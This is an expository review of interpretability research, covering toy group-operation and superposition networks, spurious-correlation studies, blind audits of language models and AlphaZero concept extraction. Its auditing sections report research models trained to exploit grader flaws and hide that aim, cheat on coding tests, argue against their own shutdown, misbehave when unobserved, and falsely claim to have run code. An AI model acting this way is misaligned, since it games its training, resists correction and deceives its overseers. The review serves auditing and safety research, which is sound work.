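| Odd | Even | $-1 - 1 = -2$ | 0 | Odd |

An output of 2 means that the combined shuffle is odd, but with an output of 0 it could be odd or even. A partner neuron with all the signs reversed outputs 2 only in the last row. The two outputs add up to 2 for every odd result and 0 for every even one.

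### Three explanations of one network

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks with a single hidden layer that combined shuffles of five cards, of which there are 120, giving 14,400 pairs. Sam Marks, who took part in the conversation that began the project, contributed the core idea of the algorithm, so the researchers had a candidate in mind when they examined the weights.

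The idea was that the network multiplies matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each shuffle $a$ so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The proposed network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$ and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $c$ is the right answer, because the product then leaves everything unchanged. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the circle method is a special case.

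The evidence looked strong. In the researchers' main network, two representations accounted for all the variation in the input weights. One assigns $+1$ to even shuffles and $-1$ to odd ones, and the other assigns each shuffle a four-by-four matrix. The corresponding traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. When the researchers deleted the part of the neurons' activity that matched the four-by-four product $\rho(ab)$, the network did worse than guessing. But they didn't work out how neurons that can only add and set negative numbers to zero would multiply such matrices. They were also puzzled that networks learned this representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size.

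In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup and at first saw the same concentration on particular representations. They then looked at the neurons' values before the network set negative ones to zero. A histogram of one neuron's values across all the shuffles had a few narrow spikes instead of a smooth spread. The neuron was nearly constant on each coset of a subgroup of 20 shuffles.

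This suggested a test they could run on every neuron. For a neuron's values $f$ and a subgroup $H$, they calculated

$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \operatorname{Var}\left[f|_{gH}\right]}{\operatorname{Var}[f]},$$

which compares the variation within the cosets $gH$ with the variation overall. A value near zero means that the neuron responds almost only to which coset a shuffle is in. Shuffles of five cards have just 156 subgroups, so the researchers tried them all. Across 228 networks trained on five or six cards, more than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below 0.000001.

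They proposed that the neurons compare places. Suppose a neuron helps determine whether card 5 ends up at the front. Card 5 ends up there only if the earlier shuffle moves it to the place from which the later shuffle takes the front card. The neuron can assign places 1 to 5 the values $-4, -2, 0, 2, 4$ for the earlier shuffle and $4, 2, 0, -2, -4$ for the later one, and add the two. If the earlier shuffle moves card 5 to place 2 and the later one takes the card from place 2, the total is $-2 + 2 = 0$. If the later one takes the card from place 1 instead, the total is $-2 + 4 = 2$, which signals that card 5 is not at the front. If it takes the card from place 4, the total is $-2 - 2 = -4$, which the neuron cuts to zero, so a second neuron with reversed signs has to detect this mismatch.

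Interventions supported this account. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. The networks improved when the researchers replaced the cut-off at zero with an absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what would otherwise take two. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the simple case of even and odd.

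The coset account still didn't explain which values a network learns or how its neurons work together. Many different sets of values cancel for matching places, and some would make a poor network because they nearly cancel for other places too. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, also repeated the interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. So passing the interventions was weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them could have refuted it.

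Wu and colleagues examined which combination of matrix entries each neuron used and how the neurons were related, and found that the matrices permute a small set of vectors. With three cards, the vectors can be pictured as the corners of a triangle, which every shuffle rotates or reflects onto itself. If a neuron's value is the horizontal position of one corner after the shuffle, it can have only three values, because the corner can be in only three places. All the shuffles that send the corner to the same place form a coset. For five cards, the usual set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

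The two earlier teams had therefore each described a real property of the same neurons. The neurons' values come from the entries of a representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and are constant on cosets, as the other team found. The new account also explained why one representation is preferred over its rival. The preferred representation's smallest set has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons, one for each pair of vectors, whereas the rival's smallest set has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons.

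### Explanations that prove something

All three teams knew the right answer for every pair of shuffles, but they had no independent record of the network's algorithm to check their explanations against. Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and others had developed. It converts an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. A good explanation should allow the program to do this without trying every input.

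The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer leads the others in that network, and how much of that lead the real network's deviations could remove. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the deviations can remove at most 3, the real network must get that input right. If they could remove 6, the program can't guarantee anything for that input. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs where the lead is larger than the possible loss. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because it only makes the idealised network differ more from the real one.

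The symmetry in the new explanation makes the idealised network's lead the same for every pair of shuffles, so the program needs to run that network only once. With $m$ neurons and $n$ shuffles, the running time grows in proportion to $mn^2$, compared with $mn^3$ for trying every pair.

The researchers tested this on 100 networks trained on five cards. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The coset explanation gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for every network, and the team could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

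The guarantees were mostly close to either 100% or 0%. Many of the networks at 0% departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues say they discovered these gaps by trying and failing to prove guarantees, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks. Yet all the networks had the properties that the earlier teams had described, so an explanation based on those properties alone would have seemed to fit every network.

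A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the researchers have to decide how to turn the explanation into a program and may be too pessimistic. The coset explanation, for example, captured something true even though its guarantee was 0%. A high guarantee is much more informative, and it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the algorithm, so it is a fairer test of discovery than a list of expected features. However, calculating a guarantee requires a right answer for every possible input, which can be worked out from the rules for combining shuffles but not for something like patient records.

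### How much the small scale helped

These researchers could run their networks on every possible input and record a complete table of each neuron's behaviour, which a Fourier transform or a search through cosets requires. With ten cards instead of five, there would be about 3.6 million shuffles and 13 trillion pairs. A protein of only 100 amino acids has about $10^{130}$ possible sequences, so anyone analysing a protein model would have to work from a tiny sample.

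Researchers could also draw on waves, representations and cosets, which were standard mathematical tools long before anyone trained these networks. Mathematicians had already listed the subgroups that Stander and colleagues searched. Someone studying a model of patient records has no comparable list of the forms a sign of disease might take.

The discoveries should still count as discoveries, even though the mathematics behind them already existed. General relativity was original even though Einstein used a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed decades earlier. Knowing about Fourier transforms wasn't enough for Nanda to predict that a network would add by rotation, and the histogram surprised people who already knew the published explanation. Mature mathematics also didn't settle the interpretation quickly, because it allowed several plausible descriptions of the same neurons, and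 the first two teams each believed that theirs was the algorithm. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about an interpretation even in a setting this simple.

Nanda later reviewed *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the post in which he first described the work on addition. He calls the work proof that researchers can recover "non-trivial and unexpected algorithms" from a trained network. He adds that a small model and a clean task made this unusually easy, that people often overrate the result, and that some details of even this network remain unexplained.

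This work is also limited as evidence for microscope AI. The researchers learned a good deal about neural networks, but the networks couldn't have contained new knowledge about which sums or shuffles are correct, because their builders already had all the right answers. The work shows that people with enough time and the right mathematics can find an unfamiliar method inside a network, but it can't show how often they would recognise an unfamiliar fact about the world.

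### Shapes that nobody planned

Unexpected structure can also appear in how a network stores features that its builders chose. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network can represent two features, each in its own dimension, and drop the rest. When the features were rarely active, the network represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

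The pattern became clearer in a larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions. The researchers plotted the average number of dimensions per feature as they made the features rarer. They found that the curve flattened out at one half, where the network had arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. To look at single features, they defined the share of a dimension that feature $i$ receives as

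$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the feature's direction in the network and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. In a pentagon of directions of length 1, the squared overlaps of one direction with all five, itself included, are 1, 0.10, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.10. They add up to 2.5, so each feature gets $1/2.5$, or two fifths of a dimension. The features in the larger network clustered around such fractions, with two thirds for triangles and three quarters for tetrahedra.

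The builders had specified every feature but none of these shapes, so the geometry was an unanticipated encoding. They found it by investigating a flat stretch in a curve, much as spikes in a histogram had led to the cosets. The discovery depended on similar advantages, since a pentagon is easy to see in two dimensions and mathematicians had long studied how points spread out on a sphere. The artificial features were simpler than those of a language model, so the same shapes may not appear in one. If a test had scored only the recovery of the five planted directions, an analyst could have earned a perfect score without noticing the pentagon.

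## Studies in which investigators were not told what was planted

The researchers who took apart arithmetic networks knew what task each network performed, but someone inspecting a model of patient records might not know that it contains anything unusual. To measure how much this knowledge matters, researchers have planted something in a model or dataset and told only some of the investigators what to look for. In related experiments called blind audits, all the investigators know that something was planted, but not what it is.

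### Image models that relied on a tag, stripes or a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer checking a model that detects knee arthritis from X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. They ask whether the usual tools for explaining a model's decisions would reveal the problem.

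The researchers trained models to judge bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grade arthritis in knees and name dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class only, such as the hands of children before puberty. They then added the same signal to images that the model had put in other classes, and counted how often its answer switched to the marked class. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

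The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. A heatmap highlights the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer. A concept score measures how much the answer depends on a concept for which the user must supply example images. An influence ranking lists the training images that most affected how the model handles a given image.

For heatmaps, they defined three measures of reliability. Let $E_s$ and $E_n$ be heatmaps from a spurious and a normal model, $x$ an ordinary image, $x^+$ the same image with the signal added, and $G$ an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal. With $S$ for the visual similarity of two heatmaps, the measures are

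$$\text{known signal} = S\big(E_s(x^+),\, G\big),$$

$$\text{cause for concern} = S\big(E_s(x),\, E_n(x)\big),$$

$$\text{false alarm} = S\big(E_n(x^+),\, E_s(x^+)\big).$$

A good method scores high on the known-signal measure and low on the other two. The cause-for-concern measure represents the engineer's situation, because a person who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. If the spurious model's heatmaps on those images look just like a normal model's, nothing will alert her. The results for bone age, across four heatmap methods, were as follows.

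| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (higher is better) | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Cause for concern (lower is better) | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| False alarm (lower is better) | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they did not highlight the blur even when it was present. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model was not using it.

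Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can't reveal a tag the user doesn't know about. I put less weight on the cause-for-concern scores than they do.

For three of the four methods, the tag scores were between 0.35 and 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak similarity, so the spurious model's heatmaps looked different on ordinary images. But the heatmaps of two normal models might differ just as much, and the engineer couldn't tell from a difference what was wrong.

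When the researchers tested for each planted concept by name, concept scores detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. They also tried a method that generates concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and didn't work for stripes or blur.

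### What a warning changed

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend each of several dog-breed models for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some models were normal and some were spurious. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of the two groups of participants about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were as follows.

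| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the spurious model. The warning alone did not help, since people who had it but saw no explanation still gave the spurious model a 4. Concept scores work only for concepts someone has chosen to test, so the one clear success was at the first degree of foreknowledge.

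Without the warning, people who saw any one of the three explanations gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation, a statistically significant difference. The influence ranking also lowered the normal model's rating, so it may just have made people wary. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered only the spurious model's rating. They seem to have raised some doubt about that model, but not enough for people to reject it.

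Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people get out of them. They also criticised the similarity measures. In their toy example, perfect heatmaps and heatmaps of pure noise had almost the same cause-for-concern scores, 0.991 and 0.996.

Their alternative replaces the person with a classifier. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and visual noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of model apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time from heatmaps and 80% to 89% from influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. With influential images, it was still right 71%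 to 86% of the time when the image being explained had no signal and came from an unaffected class.

This is good evidence against the claim that the explanations reveal nothing, but it doesn't help the engineer much. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of spurious and normal models, with a separate set for each signal, so only someone who already knew about the tag could have trained it. It is in effect a supervised probe that reads explanations instead of activations. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often can't perceive the information.

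### A gorilla in the data

In a well-known psychology experiment, people count the passes in a video of a basketball game, and about half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, adapted the experiment to data analysis. They gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken in a day. They asked one group to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and to say what else they could conclude. They asked the other group only what the data showed. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla.

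Five of the 19 students with hypotheses found the gorilla (26%), compared with 9 of the 14 without (64%). Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Their probability of finding it was about two and a half times as high. The students with hypotheses could test them without plotting the data, and many never plotted it.

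The evidence is modest because only 33 students took part. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed the data in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. They calculated that the result is about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla as if it makes no difference. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then be 86% confident in the effect. The ratio falls to three if the analysis allows for an effect in either direction. They find the effect plausible and want a larger experiment.

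The groups' instructions may also have differed in more than the hypotheses. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) quotes the free group's instructions as "Examine the data appropriately! What do you notice?", which is close to a hint to look at a plot.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object to the lesson as well as the experiment. They argue that nobody explores data without a hypothesis, because even choosing a statistical tool means assuming something about what matters. They add that a scientific discovery is not as easy to recognise in a plot as a gorilla is. In an experiment they cite, 83% of radiologists looking for nodules in lung scans missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. Felin and colleagues think the radiologists would have found it if asked to look for something unusual.

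In their reply, *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher argue that exploration and testing have separate strengths, since exploration generates ideas, many of them false, and testing separates the true ones from the false. Both sides' arguments apply to interpretability. Even using an SAE means assuming that features are sparse, but such a general assumption leaves more room for surprise than a list of three hypotheses, and plots did lead to the discovery of cosets in permutation networks and pentagons in toy models. The radiologist example also suggests that an instruction to look for anything odd is itself valuable information, which all investigators in blind audits have.

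Language models now do much of this kind of analysis. *Your AI can't see gorillas* describes an informal test that gave ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only the open-ended question. Both reported averages and correlations but missed the gorilla. When the tester uploaded an image of the plot, the models noticed that the pattern looked artificial but still didn't recognise the gorilla. Much stronger models have since replaced both. The test also had no group that was given hypotheses, so it can't show whether hypotheses make AI analysts miss things.

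*When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (2025) bears more directly on that question. Its dataset has study hours and exam scores for 75 invented students. The two are essentially unrelated, apart from a jump in scores for students who studied 20 to 25 hours a week, though most people would expect them to rise together. As the title says, LLMs that plotted the data saw what they expected to see. An expectation can evidently come from general knowledge as well as from an instruction, so a blind investigator may still have one.

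### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others ran a larger version of the auditing game that Olah's team had played. They trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in the automatic graders that developers use to train chatbots. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, and it came to exploit others too. The researchers also trained it to conceal its objective of exploiting the flaws.

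Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

This is an impressive result for blind investigation, since these teams knew less about what to look for than anyone who trains a probe. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents describing the flaws. A medical model's training records would include patients with the unnoticed sign of disease, but no document describing the sign.

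### AuditBench

A game with human teams is hard to repeat because players who know the answer can't take part again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent. They implanted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a milder method and once with a more thorough one, which produced 56 models in total.

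The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model under investigation. In most runs it also has one extra tool. At the end it submits up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write many varied prompts and returns the target's responses in bulk, without looking inside the target. Two other tools of this type reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Simpler versions, in which the agent wrote the prompts itself, made no difference.

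Tools that read or edit the model's activations did less well. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and only mildly trained not to confess, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. They lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

One of the better internal tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the easiest group, it beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. An oracle answers in words, so the agent doesn't have to interpret a list of features.

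The SAE result is some evidence against Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are good at tasks where the concept is the output, since an audit is such a task. However, the SAE tool in *AuditBench* only gave the agent features from 50 fixed, general questions. One of the planted behaviours is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and a model might show no trace of that on questions unrelated to Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped with this behaviour. The SAEs also came from the original model, before any behaviour was planted, so they may have had no features for the new behaviours.

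SAEs did help in one case. A model with hidden scepticism towards AI regulation had SAE features related to AI governance and criticism of government. With these, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. The activation oracle did better, with 14 of 16. But the test was less blind than it looks, because this model was among the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools, including the filter that selects which SAE features the agent gets.

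In another case, the SAE gave the agent a strong clue that it did not follow. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The SAE produced a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might well have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is coming up with the right hypothesis, since checking one is easy. This is also the hard part of using interpretability tools to discover unexpected structure.

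These models may be easier to audit than ones whose behaviour developed in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others, who found that narrow further training leaves readable traces in a model's activations. An agent that compared activations from before and after this training could infer what the training was about much better than an agent that only used prompts. Investigators cannot make this comparison for a model trained on patient records, because there is no earlier copy that had learned everything except the unnoticed sign.

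### Testing for a suspected behaviour by training

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, late 2026) describes a method in which the auditor must suspect a particular behaviour but need not know what triggers it. The auditor briefly trains the model on examples of that behaviour, letting only a small share of its trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn it more easily than one that doesn't.

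If $e(p)$ is a score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share $p$ of the parameters, they calculate

$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)} .$$

If training 5% of the parameters gives a score of 40 and training all of them gives 80, $R$ is 0.5. The auditor compares this with $R$ for another model, or for a behaviour that the model is unlikely to have. The share of parameters trained matters because with too few, no model learns anything, and with too many, all models learn equally well.

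Kane and colleagues made five models that misbehave only when their instructions indicate that nobody will review the answers. For example, one fails to mention obvious risks, and another argues against its own shutdown. Ten existing ways of prompting a model to reveal such behaviour couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls, but limited training could in all five cases. In a harder test without controls, they trained every model on examples of every behaviour. When they trained only 5% of the parameters, four of the five models recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour and little of the other models' behaviours. The exception was the model that leaves long tasks unfinished.

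The method also separated seven *AuditBench* models from the model they were made from, using examples that were related to the planted behaviour but didn't match it exactly. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing powerful systems quickly. The researchers had picked models that showed their behaviours clearly, so the method might do worse on the rest.

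They also tried it on behaviours that nobody had planted. An automated search by Neil Chowdhury and others had found prompts that lead the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it has run code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

Like a truth probe for implanted facts, this method tests a suspicion that someone already has, and it could be very useful for that. The auditor has to supply examples of the behaviour, or of something close to it, so the method belongs at the first or second degree of foreknowledge. It doesn't reveal the context that triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it gives false positives or misses a behaviour, and they didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

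### What the investigators knew and what earned credit

The *AuditBench* agent starts with no examples, but its instructions narrow the search a good deal. They describe the planted behaviour as misaligned and as a reproducible pattern that would matter if people used the model. They rule out ordinary limitations, responses to standard tricks, and garbled text or formatting errors. The 14 behaviours are also common concerns among AI safety researchers, such as flattery, false citations and encouraging users to become emotionally attached. An agent familiar with AI safety research could guess some of them before the first message.

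This puts the agent somewhere between the second and third degrees. Unlike the dog-breed study, this one had no group without the warning, so how much the warning contributes is unknown.

The scoring makes guessing cheaper. If the agent submits descriptions $g_1, \dots, g_{10}$ and the planted behaviour is $b$, its score is

$$\max_{i}\; \text{match}(g_i, b),$$

where a match counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Like the coverage score for chess SAEs, this credits the best match and ignores the rest. An agent with one right answer and nine wrong ones succeeds, although its precision is only 10%. The instructions even encourage it to submit close to ten and to keep candidates it is unsure of. If there were 50 equally plausible worries, ten picked at random would include the right one 20% of the time. The average success rate on the hardest group of models was 22.2%. The true number of plausible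 worries is anyone's guess, so it would help to know how an agent scores without any access to the model.

These rules are reasonable for comparing audit tools, because a developer can check ten reports by hand, and missing a dangerous behaviour is usually worse than chasing nine false leads. The rules are a poor fit for microscope AI, where false leads can take far more work to rule out and the most valuable finding may be one that the builder didn't plant.

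After their first round of investigations of the *AuditBench* models, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviours other than the planted ones. One was reproducible. After finishing an answer, some models invented the user's next message and added it to their own. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the more thorough training against confession.

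The cause was a mistake in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% of responses on a targeted test to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives. The scan had flagged other oddities, but they appeared less than 1% of the time when the researchers tried to reproduce them.

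The invented messages are a clear example of the fourth degree of foreknowledge, in which the models have a real property that their builders didn't expect. The discovery came from reading outputs rather than studying activations, and it required a separate search because the scoring rule didn't count such findings. An agent that reported only the invented messages would have failed the audit. An agent might also have left them out, since the instructions tell it to ignore formatting errors.

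## Findings reported from models with no planted answer

At the end of an audit, the builder can check the guesses against what they planted. There is no comparable record of what AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess engine, learned by playing against itself. It became stronger than any person, so it may well contain chess knowledge that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find some of this knowledge in the network and teach it to grandmasters, which is close to what the microscope proposal describes.

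### Searching AlphaZero for chess concepts

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible lines of play and choose one. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), which describes the study in detail, treats a concept as a direction in the network's activations that distinguishes the line the search chose from lines it rejected.

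To find positions where such a concept was likely to matter, the researchers first generated 1,308 games from a wide range of openings and compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, both stronger than the best human players. They kept the 3,974 positions where the two versions preferred different moves and the difference mattered according to the stronger version's evaluation.

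For each position, they looked for the direction $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j .$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ denotes the activations $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ denotes the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. Keeping $\lVert v \rVert_1$ small favours directions that involve few units. A direction of all zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin. Suppose two units have the values (2, 5) and then (3, 4) along the chosen line, and (1, 6) and then (2, 1) along a rejected one. Only the first unit is higher in the chosen line both times, so it can serve as the concept.

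This step needs no labels, but before using the method with almost no foreknowledge, the researchers tested it at the first degree of foreknowledge, on concepts that had labels. Directions representing which pieces were on the board gave the right ordering for 95% to 99% of new positions, and directions representing strategic themes did so for 90% to 92%. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along a theme's direction also helped it solve puzzles on that theme.

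A direction derived from a single position might describe only that position. To test whether a concept was more general, the researchers collected other positions that fitted it and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, the student, to copy the final version's moves on some of them. They chose a student that agreed with the final version less than 20% of the time, so that it had something to learn. In the examples Schut presents, this student did better on unseen positions than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Requiring a suitable student removed 97.6% of the concepts.

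A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept from $k$ directions of either set and calculated

$$\text{novelty} = e_{\text{human}}(k) - e_{\text{AlphaZero}}(k),$$

where $e$ is the squared error. They kept a concept only if this was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. A positive score means that the concept is easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than human ones. It doesn't mean that no grandmaster knows it, and Schut acknowledges that judging novelty in chess is partly subjective.

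### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then each tried puzzles covering three or four concepts. They tried four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Schut reports.

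| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would put it seven standard errors above zero. But if each of the 13 changes was a whole number of puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. A gain of that size is still more than luck would usually produce, but the evidence is much less decisive than the reported standard error suggests.

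In a puzzle for one of the concepts the players were learning, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Players have long provoked pawn moves like this, but Schut suggests that the strategic sacrifice this one prepared may be new. The players who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

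The method produces a direction and a set of example positions, so nobody had to put this concept into words, and the grandmasters never saw a label. This is an advantage over methods that rely on a written description, because people can learn from examples of something they can't name.

The study had no control group of players, and no puzzles on concepts that the players hadn't studied. The players may simply have learned to look for surprising moves like an engine's. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The player who started with no correct answers gained the most and the one who started with the most gained the least, which would be expected if part of the change was luck. Schut replies that these players already work extensively with engines, and that a general improvement would also be valuable. But the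 scores may understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

The study had no control group of players who studied AlphaZero's lines in randomly chosen positions, and this matters more for microscope AI than for chess. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, which AlphaZero can output without anyone examining its activations. The researchers used the activations to select the positions, but without a control group we can't tell whether that selection helped the players. They made this comparison only for the student networks. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) describe the small study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

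Related work on chess has not yet gone as far. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) compared chosen and rejected lines of play in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. The features it presents are hand-picked and familiar, such as a threat by a rook, and a classifier that used the sparse autoencoder's features to tell the two kinds of line apart had an F1 score of only 0.58. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another model of grandmaster strength. Human concepts such as control of the centre were detectable with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain chess knowledge that people lack, or they may encode familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, as Othello-GPT did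 with the black and white pieces that researchers probed for.

### Rhymes and sums in a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for unfamiliar algorithms in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the calculations of part of each layer. They built a more readable copy of the model from the transcoder's 30 million features and, for each prompt, drew a graph of which features influenced which. Because each graph describes the copy, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by intervening on that model.

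In one experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. Language models produce one word at a time, and the researchers had expected this one to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

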